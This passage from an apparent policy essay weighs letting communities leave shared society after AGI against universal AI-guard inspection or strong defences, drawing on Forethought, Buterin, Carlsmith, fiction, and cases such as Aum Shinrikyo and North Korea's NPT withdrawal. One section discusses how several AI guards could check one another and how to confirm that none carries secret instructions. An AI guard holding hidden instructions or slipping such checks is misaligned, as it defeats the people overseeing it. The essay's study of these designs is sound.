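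Tegmark's world would handle the plague laboratory well, because its surveillance is extreme and nobody can resist the AI. It also offers far more variety than most people have today. But its inhabitants cannot change the universal rules or remove the AI that enforces them. The rules also extend beyond preventing catastrophes. The AI limits how many children people may have, and some people resent this. The world more or less has the first five parts of conditional exit but lacks the last two.

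In Robert Heinlein's story "Coventry" (1940), a future America requires only that its citizens avoid harming each other. David MacKinnon, who has punched a man, refuses psychological treatment and chooses exile in Coventry, a territory behind an impassable barrier. He expects to live there as a free individualist but finds rival governments of exiles, and the first one he meets confiscates his belongings and jails him. Two of these governments secretly join forces to break out and attack the society that expelled them. MacKinnon swims under the barrier to warn that society and discovers that a friend, an undercover agent, has already done so.

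Coventry has a border but no regular inspection, so the outside world depends on a spy and a repentant exile. A barrier also protects poorly once the people behind it can work on ways through. But Heinlein's exiles are an unusual sample, because most of them have already hurt someone and rejected treatment. People who left because they disliked their neighbours' religion would probably be less interested in returning with an army. Authors also choose events to suit a plot, so neither book is evidence about how often such arrangements fail.

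### Whether this still counts as leaving

The entrepreneur Peter Thiel wrote that space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Forethought quotes this as an example of the libertarian hope for space. People with that hope will say that conditional exit isn't exit at all, because settlers remain subject to a stronger power however far they go.

This objection applies even if the guard behaves well. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A guard that can defeat the settlement at will seems to be in the master's position, even if it never gives an order. Forethought accepts that its plan is incompatible with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy, and that for some people it would make the future less valuable.

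The usual reply is that a narrow list leaves most of life free. The islanders could abolish money, restore the monarchy, teach their children in Latin or work two days a week, and no inspector would object. People who leave a country today don't escape every shared rule either, since piracy is illegal even on the high seas. Forethought adds that the alternatives could be much worse, such as a wise AI that makes all the important decisions in each star system, or a future that gives up diversity altogether. Pettit's own view also leaves some room for a reply, since he thinks power doesn't dominate people who can effectively control how it is used. A guard that could only enforce the list, under rules the settlers helped to write, would be less like a master than a guard that merely chose to be kind.

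Whether the reply succeeds depends on why people are leaving. It is a good answer to people who dislike the mainland's customs, laws or taxes, but not to people who object to being watched. For people fleeing a tyrannical world authority, it depends on who controls the monitoring, because a tyrant who controlled it would know where they had gone. Conditional exit therefore keeps most of what Nozick and Alexander wanted from exit, but could easily lose the insurance against tyranny that Caplan wanted.

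Forethought largely agrees. It says that nobody should trust any current government with this kind of surveillance, and that it would probably oppose its own plan without a guarantee that the guard would enforce only the narrow code. It thinks such guarantees will likely be possible eventually.

### How a short list grows

The night-watchman post proposes a guard with a short list of duties, but the list grows quickly. At first the guard prevents wars and pandemics and, reasonably, stops rival superintelligences from interfering with it. A few paragraphs later it also blocks claims to space, prevents entrenched AI-run dictatorships and polices unfair negotiation. In one example, the United States may not extract a deal from Muslim countries by threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad. A commenter wonders about adding AI propaganda to the list, but concedes that it is hard to distinguish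 from legitimate influence. There is a decent argument for each addition, but a guard that did all this would be ruling on ordinary diplomacy.

Lists also grow because enforcing one rule requires others. A ban on engineered germs leads to a register of laboratories, then to a ban on unregistered laboratories, and then perhaps to limits on the privacy that would let someone hide one. Inspectors can then enter many more buildings, even though the added rules address no new danger.

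Prohibitions on cruelty are especially likely to expand. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario bans slavery and torture in space, and its planners say that advanced AI might have to think hard about exactly what those words cover. In a discussion of the scenario, one person suggested that the authorities might also enforce exit rights, and added that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. Inspectors enforcing that rule would soon want to inspect schools as well.

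So the rule for amending the list matters at least as much as the list. Forethought argues that a broad code that is hard to change could block moral progress for ever, while a minimal code that is easy to change would invite rogues to find gaps in it or rewrite it. It suggests that everyone might vote on new prohibitions, but doesn't specify who counts as "everyone". If every digital mind has a vote, a settlement can win by copying its citizens. To outvote the eight billion people alive today, each of the five thousand islanders would need about 1.6 million copies. One vote per settlement would avoid this, but would reward groups for splitting into many tiny ones.

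The night-watchman post would require a consensus of the major powers but doesn't name them, because the United States and China may not matter in a hundred years. Requiring consensus makes the list as hard to shorten as to extend. MacAskill's proposal that new institutions expire unless people reauthorise them seems better suited to the problem. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the Americans.

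If this were applied to the list, each prohibition would lapse after, say, twenty years unless a large majority renewed it. Inspectors would then have to keep explaining why they needed to enter the islanders' buildings. But a defector could wait for a prohibition to lapse, or block its renewal. A ban on engineered plagues should probably last until its replacement is ready, while the extra powers inspectors have gained under it could expire automatically.

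### Who inspects the inspector

A guard strong enough to control every settlement would also be the most dangerous thing in each of them. Forethought also admits that choosing between one shared design for guards and many different ones involves the same trade-off as it does for safeguards against a deadly germ.

People could put several different guards in the same settlement instead of giving each settlement a different one. Suppose there are three, each with a 1% chance of missing a forbidden project and a 1% chance of condemning a harmless one, independently of the others. The group's error rates depend on how many guards have to agree before they act.

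| Guards that must agree | Chance of missing a real project | Chance of acting against a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

A sensible scheme could combine these rules. It could let any single guard pause suspicious work, because a mistaken pause does limited harm, but require all three to agree before imposing a lasting penalty. The figures are optimistic, because guards trained on similar data or built by the same company would tend to make the same mistakes.

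The night-watchman post considers other ways to divide power. One AI could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision falls within the guard's duties, and a third could carry it out. Alternatively, China could build a guard to oversee America and its allies, and America could build one to oversee the rest of the world. Each power would have some protection against the other's guard, but the post doesn't settle what happens if one guard tries to stop an invasion and the other tries to stop the intervention. The islanders would be under the American guard and would have no guard of their own.

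Before any guard starts work, the major powers would have to agree on its instructions and confirm that nobody had added secret ones. A sceptical commenter doubts that better machines will be enough, because governments could already have handed their disputes to impartial people, and powerful governments have rarely done so. The commenter grants that a guard that could not misuse what it learned would be a bigger advance. Forethought points to research on "structured transparency", which aims to let an inspector learn the answer to one question and nothing else. A sensor in the islanders' laboratory might report whether anyone had made a listed germ but keep no record of the medicines the islanders were developing.

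The islanders would still need a way to check that the sensor did only that. They could examine its design, choose one at random from a large batch and take it apart, or ask experts from a country they trusted to inspect it for them. Settlers around another star would have fewer options, because the only machine capable of examining their guard might be another copy of it.

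## The case for strong defences instead of universal oversight

If the islanders couldn't hurt anyone outside, nobody would need to check guards or sensors, and the islanders could lock any building they liked. Advocates of strong defences doubt claim 2, that a small community could do catastrophic harm to everyone, or hope to make it false by spending on vaccines, clean air and secure software rather than on inspectors.

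### Defensive acceleration

The best-known plan of this kind is d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The name is short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin first set out the plan in *My techno-optimism* (2023), after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but thought that the direction of progress mattered too and that the pursuit of profit alone wouldn't lead to the right one. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, and Buterin favours those that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority.

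In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. People's pocket air testers download an update to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern hospital are due within weeks. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and two months later the virus is gone.

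Suppose an infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people follow health advice and each of them passes on two-thirds fewer infections, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × ⅔), or 0.9, and the outbreak dies out even if the other 40% ignore the advice. These defences suit a world where people may leave because they still work when a large minority takes no part, whereas a single uninspected laboratory can defeat an inspection regime.

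A germ designed to spread would be harder to stop. If each infected person would normally infect twelve others, the same measures would only bring the average down to 3.6, and the outbreak would still grow quickly. So claim 2 might still be true for a plague from the islanders' laboratory, even if air filters and masks can end a natural pandemic.

Buterin also has a political reason for wanting defence to be easy. He thinks decentralised, democratic and liberal societies do best when people can easily protect themselves. When they can't, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia whose peoples long stayed out of reach of lowland states. For the same reason, he criticises people who want decentralised AI but neglect defence. He thinks that in a world that favours attackers, somebody will eventually offer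 to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently.

He is equally wary of Bostrom's freedom tags, because the people at the centre are often the source of the danger. He points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Covid's origin is still disputed, but the WHO's delay alone shows that a central authority can make a mistake on everyone's behalf.

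### Whether the defences would be ready in time

Buterin found one criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling: good defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might arrive in six years. He would first make people legally liable for harm their AI does, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90–99% for a year or two.

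Under this scheme, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission every week. The permission would apply to every chip or to none, so the three bodies couldn't single out a country. Buterin would exempt consumer computers, and he accepts less than full coverage partly to avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries. An island with a modest stock of older chips could therefore keep using them during the pause. With nearly everyone else's chips switched off, it would own a much larger share of those still running.

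Computer security is the most promising area for defence. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reported in September 2026 that Buterin thinks it "naturally" favours defenders once developers change how they build software. He reasons that an AI able to prove very hard theorems could also prove that a program is secure. Such a proof rules out every attack that the definition of "secure" covers. Writing the definition is the difficult part, because it can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important. Biology has no equivalent, since nobody can rewrite the human body from scratch and prove that no germ will harm it.

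In October Vitalik Buterin praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking material out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he would much rather limit what a model can do than who may use it. He fears a society in which people's nationality and credentials determine which AI they can use. He also wants as much time as possible to repair old software before the most powerful attacks arrive. There may be some time for this, since an earlier Moonshot model that anyone can download, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. But the islanders could train Kimi 3.1 on the missing material if they had the computing power.

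In November, Buterin called a brake on AI hopeless and warned against safety for the few, according to Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026). That fits badly with wanting as much time as possible, unless he expects choices like Moonshot's to provide it. In his latest statement, covered in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* on 1 December 2026, he attacks a strategy called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. He argues that this would concentrate decisions in a few hands and make even the safety-minded companies distrust each other. He would prefer to spread defensive capacity widely, split up the weights of AI models (the numbers that determine how they behave), and give more people access to models they can run themselves.

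The islanders would be among those people. Wide access helps defenders more than attackers only if the same AI is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them, and if people then install the fixes. Computer security might meet both conditions. Nuclear missiles are the standard counterexample. No country can reliably stop a large attack, so governments rely on the threat of retaliation.

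### People outside the defences

Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, has tried to make d/acc concrete in a project called AI Pathways. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios, drawing on interviews with Buterin and others. One relies on powerful AI tools with little independence, and the other follows d/acc. The institute's *two new ai futures mapped out* describes both as plausible futures for AI by 2035, not as predictions or endorsements.

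In the d/acc scenario, communities run solar panels and batteries that earn money by supplying the main electricity grid and can disconnect from it during a blackout. The income gives people a reason to join, so nobody has to force them. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The scenario includes a warning about "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poorer ones stay vulnerable. A reader of the launch post agreed, and added that batteries with several days' capacity are currently prohibitively expensive.

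The islanders could presumably stay outside such a system and look after themselves. People in poorer regions are outside it because they can't pay, and they would suffer most if something escaped from the island. Strong defences could therefore make claim 2 false for rich communities while billions of people remained exposed. Subsidised filters and vaccines would help, but somebody would have to collect the money, and communities that had left might refuse to contribute.

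### The Culture and its leavers

Iain M. Banks's novels depict the Culture, a galactic civilisation that tolerates exits on an enormous scale. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats, and nobody needs money. In a 1994 essay about the Culture, Banks argued that states would struggle to control people in space. A government can surround a rebellious enclave on a planet, but a self-sufficient habitat can move away, and attacking it might destroy whatever made it worth keeping.

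People and ships leave the Culture all the time. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a large Peace Faction secedes rather than fight the Idirans, a religious empire. The Culture lets the faction go despite having no overwhelming advantage at the start of the war, which lasts 48 years and kills about 850 billion people. But pacifists pose little threat, so this shows only that a society does not need to be invincible to let harmless people leave.

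*Excession* (1996) has a more worrying example. A giant ship called the *Sleeper Service* has dropped out of normal Culture life, and the Culture lets it wander, followed by another ship. Over several decades it builds some 80,000 warships without its escort discovering them. The *Sleeper Service* turns out to be working for part of the Culture's own intelligence service. If it had been hostile, the Culture's survival would have depended on having far more ships, factories and Minds than any one leaver could assemble.

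The same book shows the limits of the Culture's tolerance for its neighbours. The Affront are a species that enjoys cruelty and has bred it into the animals and people it rules. They can't seriously threaten the Culture, but a few Minds find the Affront so intolerable that they trick them into starting a war, which would give the Culture an excuse to reform them. The Culture's overwhelming strength lets it either ignore leavers or interfere with them, and its neighbours have to hope that it chooses well. A world that relied on air filters and secure software would be safer from its neighbours without gaining this kind of power over them.

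### Can goodness compete?

A society that nobody can hurt might still lose out to neighbours that care only about growth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in "Can goodness compete?", a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He suspects that power decides who wins a competition and that power isn't the same as goodness. If he is right, every chance to give up some goodness for more power favours whoever takes it.

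Carlsmith thinks people will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers after AGI, but that human values could still do well if AIs worked on people's behalf, much as a hired guard protects somebody else's children. He also assumes that engineers have learned to give AI the goals they intend. Even then, some goals might put whoever holds them at a disadvantage.

He then separates two kinds of harmful competition that he thinks people often confuse. In a negative-sum dynamic, everyone ends up worse off than under some available alternative. Suppose two civilisations could settle fifty galaxies each, but racing would make each burn 30% of what it reached, leaving it with the equivalent of 35. Both would gain by agreeing to go slowly, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach and to trust.

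The harder problem arises even if nobody wastes anything by mistake. It concerns the strategy-stealing assumption, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's name for the idea, roughly, that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy their rivals' strategies. For example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible might compete with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need territory, factories and weapons, so the utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the very end, and then make happy minds instead of paperclips.

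This fails if a rival can use a strategy that the utilitarian is unwilling to copy. Carlsmith's main example is a rival with "locust-like" values, who wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian wouldn't, because the galaxy was the reason for going there, and even the paperclip maker would think it a terrible waste.

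Bargaining works with the paperclip maker because both sides want some of the galaxy left over. A locust wants to burn it, so an agreement to slow down would take away what it values and offer nothing in return. An agreement to avoid an arms race would fail for the same reason if locusts enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith compares making concessions to locusts with co-operating with a machine programmed to betray its partner every time. A locust might stay behind a border it couldn't break through, but the defences would be keeping it there, and the treaty would add little.

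Locusts are an extreme case. Good agents may also refuse to lie or exploit anyone, or may need to protect frail human bodies. They may spend longer thinking while less cautious rivals launch their ships. Some may spend resources making sure their descendants share their values, which a rival wouldn't care about. Carlsmith admits that he can choose whichever rival suits his argument, and that the actual competitors may be less dangerous.

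The usual remedy is to prevent or limit the competition. An authority could forbid people to create agents with locust-like values, or could restrict space settlement, population growth, military build-up or even technological progress. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. The authority might not foresee every new competitor, and the resulting system might be far worse than the one people had in mind, for example by stagnating or becoming totalitarian.

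Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts that built spaceships and fought intelligent enemies would have to be very intelligent, and perhaps any mind like that is conscious. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. But he doubts that competition would preserve things like kindness to the weak, and thinks the result could plausibly be very bad.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need "a good deal" of prevention or constraint, at least for locust-like values, despite the risks. When an audience member remarked that this sounded much like what liberal democracies already do to capitalism, he agreed that he wasn't departing far from it. The conclusion is more demanding for exit rights, because it gives a reason to stop a settlement that has never attacked anybody and may never intend to.

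### Two colonies that start equal

A rival less extreme than a locust can still take over. Suppose two colonies, the Savers and the Spenders, each start with one unit of wealth. The Savers reinvest their whole surplus and grow by 10% a year. The Spenders spend 30% of theirs on art, holidays and care for the old, so they grow by 7%.

| Year | Savers' wealth | Spenders' wealth | Spenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
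| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 11 | 5.4 | 33% |
| 50 | 117 | 29 | 20% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 868 | 6% |
| 200 | 190 million | 753,000 | 0.4% |

After a century the Spenders are 868 times as rich as they were at the start, and nobody has harmed them. But they would be unlikely to win a war or to have much say in anything that depended on wealth.

A fixed frontier would stop the divergence, but perhaps too late for the Spenders. If there were only enough material for 1,000 units of wealth, and each colony kept whatever it took first, the material would run out in about year 71. The Spenders would then own about 12% of it permanently.

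The Spenders would do much better if the two colonies divided the material equally beforehand and the border held. The Savers would fill their half by about year 65 and the Spenders theirs by about year 92, so living well would delay the Spenders by 27 years without losing them any territory. But when the Savers ran out of room, they would be six times as rich as the Spenders. The Spenders would have to be able to defend the border against a neighbour that much richer, or somebody else would have to guarantee it.

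Growth in deep space would not follow this table for long, because no colony can expand faster than light. If two colonies spread through separate regions and one travels 1% faster, it covers only about 3% more space (1.01³), however long they continue. But if both expand in every direction from the same star, the faster one reaches each new galaxy first. A locust's 1% advantage could therefore be trivial or decisive, depending on whether anyone had divided up the territory before departure.

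### Attack and defence in space

One reader of Carlsmith's talk thinks Carlsmith exaggerates the danger from locusts. The reader guesses there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space in most respects, and infers that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Distances in space are huge and fast travel takes a lot of energy, so whoever arrives first can devote a small part of their resources to defence, and an attacker would have to use far more to dislodge them.

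The reader also mentions a serious counterargument. The most efficient structures in space may be enormous and too slow to dodge an attack. Settlers would then have to choose between efficiency and safety, so defence would require far more resources than it first appears.

The 20% figure also depends on what people already own. Defences protect whoever reaches a galaxy first, even if that is a locust. In the first-come version of the colony example, nobody attacks, yet the Spenders end up with 12% of the material. If fast-growing settlers could claim most of the unoccupied universe before more thoughtful people had decided what to do with it, perfect defences would make those claims permanent.

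Another participant in the discussion objected that an advantage for defenders is incompatible with vacuum decay, the expanding bubble of altered physics on Stone's list of galactic dangers. The first reader replied that "defence-dominant" meant only that people could hold on to resources that others wanted with little effort. The reader put vacuum decay in a separate category because it gives nobody any resources, but estimated a chance of around 40% that causing it is physically possible.

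That makes leaving everyone alone look much riskier. Suppose the two guesses are independent, and that if vacuum decay is possible, somebody will eventually cause it everywhere that matters. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so the expected loss rises from 20% to 52%. The reader's numbers are rough, and the expansion of the universe might save some distant regions, but the reader still favours serious precautions wherever defence lacks a clear advantage or people don't yet know whether it has one.

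Constraining competition at home could also leave a civilisation unprepared for hostile aliens. When a questioner raised this, Carlsmith conceded that a peaceful civilisation would probably lose to a fully developed one that cared only about power. He guesses that life is so rare that no aliens will be close enough to matter.

### When strong defences protect a cruel colony

Avi Parrack, who proposed the licences and escorts for departing settlers, used to think that a universe where defence was easier than attack would need little government, because settlers could scatter refuges through the dark space between the stars, where even a swarm of locusts wouldn't bother to hunt for them. Parrack dropped this view after realising that people could survive in those refuges while the rest of the universe became horrific or dull.

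Parrack distinguishes three cases:

- In an offence-dominant universe, conflict between civilisations could kill everyone, so they may need a strong common government simply to survive.
- In a defence-dominant universe, people can protect themselves, but a cruel settlement can protect itself too. Others might decide that endless torture justified a war and send a fleet, only to find that it could do nothing.
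- In a goodness-dominant universe, civilisations tend to become better as they mature, and the good ones do well in competition. Anyone could then buy a probe and leave without a permit.

The third case is about values and the other two are about weapons, so it could occur alongside either of them. Parrack thinks good values are unlikely to prevail so easily, though they may have enough of an advantage for people to get by. If that advantage is too small, Parrack thinks space will need some government, whichever side has the military advantage.

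Strong defences do not settle the argument about exits, because even defences that make the mainland safe do nothing for the digital minds in the locked building. If the islanders' own defences are just as good, they also remove the threat of intervention, which may have been the only thing restraining the people who run the building. Communities with the strong cultural defences Ramsahoye recommends might not even hear that anyone outside objected.

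The danger depends on the kind of defence, however. Vaccines and air filters protect the mainland from a plague without making the island harder to enter. Unhackable software protects the mainland's power stations, but it also protects the computers on which the islanders keep their captives. In deep space, distance protects every settlement, whether or not it deserves protection. A government on Earth could invest mainly in medical defences and keep enough soldiers to rescue people from the island, though the islanders would then rely on its restraint, as the Culture's neighbours do.

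## What separatist communities and withdrawing states have done

Past separations show how some became dangerous and why officials who had warnings didn't act on them sooner. We can't use these cases to estimate how often communities that leave after AGI will attack outsiders, because no community has yet left with a superintelligence and automated factories. Every calculation in the argument so far has used an invented number for that rate.

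### Rajneeshpuram

In 1981 followers of the Indian mystic Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, later known as Osho, bought a ranch in thinly populated Wasco County, Oregon, and built a town there called Rajneeshpuram. By 1984 it had about 7,000 residents. It was legally a city, with a mayor and a police force made up of followers. Members also moved into the nearby town of Antelope, which had a few dozen people, won its elections and renamed it Rajneesh. So a group can take over a community by voting if the community has to admit newcomers.

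The county still had a say over what the commune could build, and Oregon's attorney general was arguing that a city run by a religious group was unconstitutional. In 1984 the commune's leaders set out to win the county elections. They bused in homeless people from around the country to vote, but the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, refused to register thousands of newcomers. Some of the leaders also contaminated food at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town, hoping to keep other voters at home. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, 751 people fell ill, including Proffitt, and nobody died.

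Some local people suspected the commune at once, but health officials at first blamed the restaurants' own staff. The commune's role emerged a year later, when Rajneesh publicly accused his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, who had just left for Europe. Investigators then searched the commune and found its laboratory. They also learned of a plot to murder the federal prosecutor for Oregon. By the time Sheela pleaded guilty to attempted murder and assault in 1986, most of the residents had left.

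Having its own police helped the commune keep its secrets, because the nearest officers answered to the people who had ordered the crime. The state police and the FBI always had the right to investigate, but they mainly lacked evidence until somebody inside talked.

A defender of exit could argue, probably correctly, that full independence would have prevented the poisoning, because the leaders attacked the county for its power over them and an independent Rajneeshpuram would have had no county election to steal. But Sheela's crimes also included wiretapping inside the commune and an attempt to kill Rajneesh's doctor, which had little to do with the county's power. Leaders willing to do that to their own side might not have been safe neighbours if they had their own border and courts.

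### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1984, Asahara Shoko founded the Japanese religious movement that became Aum Shinrikyo. Tokyo's government recognised it as a religious corporation in August 1989. According to an article reposted by the Cult Education Institute, a 1951 law protecting religious freedom made it hard in practice for the government to oversee such groups, which let Aum operate for years. Three months after the recognition, Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer for members' families, disappeared with his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in their home but arrested nobody.

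Kakimi Takashi, who oversaw the later investigation, published a book about it in 2025. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of the book by a journalist who was a tabloid reporter at the time of the attacks, gives this sequence of events:

- In June 1994 Aum released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. Local police fixed their suspicions on a resident.
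- By August the police knew that the casualties included a judge who was hearing a case about Aum, and that an Aum affiliate had bought suspicious chemicals.
- On 16 November the national police laboratory found traces of sarin in soil collected near Aum's compound in Yamanashi.
- In February 1995 Aum kidnapped a man in Tokyo, who died. The police then set a raid for 22 March.
- On 20 March Aum released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Fourteen people died and more than 6,000 suffered injuries.

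The police therefore had laboratory evidence against Aum about four months before the attack. By then jurisdiction and officers' safety were greater obstacles to a raid than religious freedom. Only three regional forces had jurisdiction, and Tokyo's much larger force could not join in until Aum committed a crime in the capital. Senior officers feared for the lives of the people they would send into the compound, and needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. They met repeatedly without setting a date for a raid. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so someone may have warned the group that the raid was coming.

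Legal protection probably did more harm earlier, between 1989 and 1994, when it gave police a reason not to investigate. But the last four months are a problem for supporters of universal oversight, because inspectors had found what they were looking for and still didn't enter the site in time. A world inspectorate that needed the agreement of several governments might be even slower. Aum also worked across borders. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that it had a property in Australia, a helicopter from Russia, and contacts in the United States who helped it raise money and buy equipment.

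Afterwards a Tokyo court dissolved Aum as a legal body and parliament banned the possession of sarin, but members could keep practising their faith. By 2001 they had to admit inspectors at any time and report their membership and finances every three months. This arrangement is close to conditional exit. Aum's successors have carried out no similar attack since, perhaps partly because of the inspections, though Aum had also lost its leader and most of its money.

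### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a shared safety rule that includes a right to leave. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

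North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA had authorised inspectors to look beyond the sites it had declared. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) report that North Korea gave two reasons, a military exercise that it found threatening and its view that the inspectors lacked objectivity. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier.

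The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* concludes that North Korea failed to give proper notice if it was relying on Article X alone, but that this doesn't necessarily make the withdrawal invalid. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* explains that the notice period is meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal. By North Korea's count, the Council had only one day. *NPT Withdrawal* also criticizes the Council for never deciding whether North Korea could leave and keep facilities that make material for bombs.

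More time might not have helped. In 1993, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, China would not agree to act against North Korea, so the UN Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, which it refused to do. In 2003, a full three months' notice would have ended on 10 April. The Council had not even issued a statement by then, because China and Russia blocked one, the Acronym Institute reported at the time. The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and again after its second in 2009 (International Peace Institute, 2010). AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that the country has conducted six tests and probably has dozens of warheads.

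North Korea's withdrawal comes closest of the three cases to using exit as a way to defect, though its suspicious conduct began while it was still a member. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It expelled the IAEA's remaining inspectors at the end of December 2002 and announced its withdrawal shortly afterwards, which let it argue that it no longer had to admit any. Withdrawal could appeal to other states under suspicion for the same legal reason. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* points out that leaving would put Iran on the same legal footing as Israel, India and Pakistan, whose weapons programmes break no treaty they belong to.

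Other states did not follow North Korea out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), at least at first. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned that they might, but seven years later the International Peace Institute still described North Korea as the only member ever to have declared its withdrawal. Most members had allies, trade and a reputation to lose, so they still had reason to stay. The islanders' neighbours might have similar reasons.

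Most proposals for reform keep the right to withdraw but make it less useful to states that cheat. The Acronym Institute suggests that the Council could have ordered North Korea to restore the situation that existed before it broke the rules. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed that the Council pass a binding rule in advance. Under this rule, a state caught breaking its inspection agreement could still leave the treaty, but its nuclear equipment and material would stay under inspection. In 2009 the Council adopted a weaker version, Resolution 1887, in which it promised to consider any withdrawal notice without delay, affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back what they had sold.

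A similar rule would let the islanders leave but make them return any AI chips they had bought under the treaty. This works only for equipment that someone else supplied. North Korea built its main plutonium-producing reactor itself, so no supplier could have reclaimed it, and the same would be true of chips that settlers made in their own factories. Resolution 1887 also doesn't oblige China or Russia to vote for anything when a state actually gives notice of withdrawal.

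### Separatists who threatened nobody

Most communities that live apart never appear in histories of terrorism or arms control. The best documented are the Amish, Christians who limit their use of technology and keep their distance from the wider society. *Amish Population Profile 2026* (Elizabethtown College, 2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, in 3,285 church districts of 20 to 40 households each. At least 85% of their children join the church as adults. American governments have made large exceptions for them, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Hutterites number roughly 50,000, in more than 500 colonies.

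Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York State, is a closer comparison with Rajneeshpuram because it also has its own local government and grew fast, reaching more than 30,000 residents by 2020. It quarrelled with its neighbours for decades over land, schools and bloc voting. In 2017 voters in the surrounding town of Monroe agreed to let it become a separate town, which eased the dispute somewhat. Both sides used lawyers and elections, and neither resorted to poisoning, as some members of Rajneeshpuram had.

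Even the Amish have had a violent offshoot. The leader of a breakaway settlement at Bergholz, Ohio, had quarrelled with other Amish bishops, and in 2011 members of the settlement broke into the homes of Amish opponents and forcibly cut their beards and hair. The attacks frightened the victims but did not endanger the rest of the world.

The rate at which separatist communities carry out serious attacks can't be reliably estimated from the cases people remember. People know about Rajneeshpuram and Aum because of their attacks, while a commune that broke up over a minor argument left little trace. Two serious attacks would be a rate of 1% among 200 communities but 0.01% among 20,000. Nobody has a full count of communities, and it isn't clear what counts as one, since the Amish could be one community or 3,285.

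Even a perfect record is limited evidence of safety. There were 2,363 Amish districts in 2017, so the years to 2026 add up to roughly 25,000 district-years. It seems that no district attacked outsiders in that time. If so, the usual statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that a district's yearly chance of doing so is below about 3 in 25,000, or roughly one in 8,500. The earlier calculations of cumulative risk often assumed one in a million. Confirming that from experience would take three million district-years without an attack, or about 900 years at the present number of districts.

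This also treats the districts as independent, although they share a religion that forbids violence. The Amish have mostly refused the kind of technology that makes the islanders worrying, and police with a warrant can enter an Amish farm like any other. The good behaviour of the Amish is therefore weak evidence about people with automated factories whom nobody may inspect. It does show that wanting to live apart is a poor predictor of wanting to hurt anyone.

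### Does leaving calm people or concentrate the hostile?

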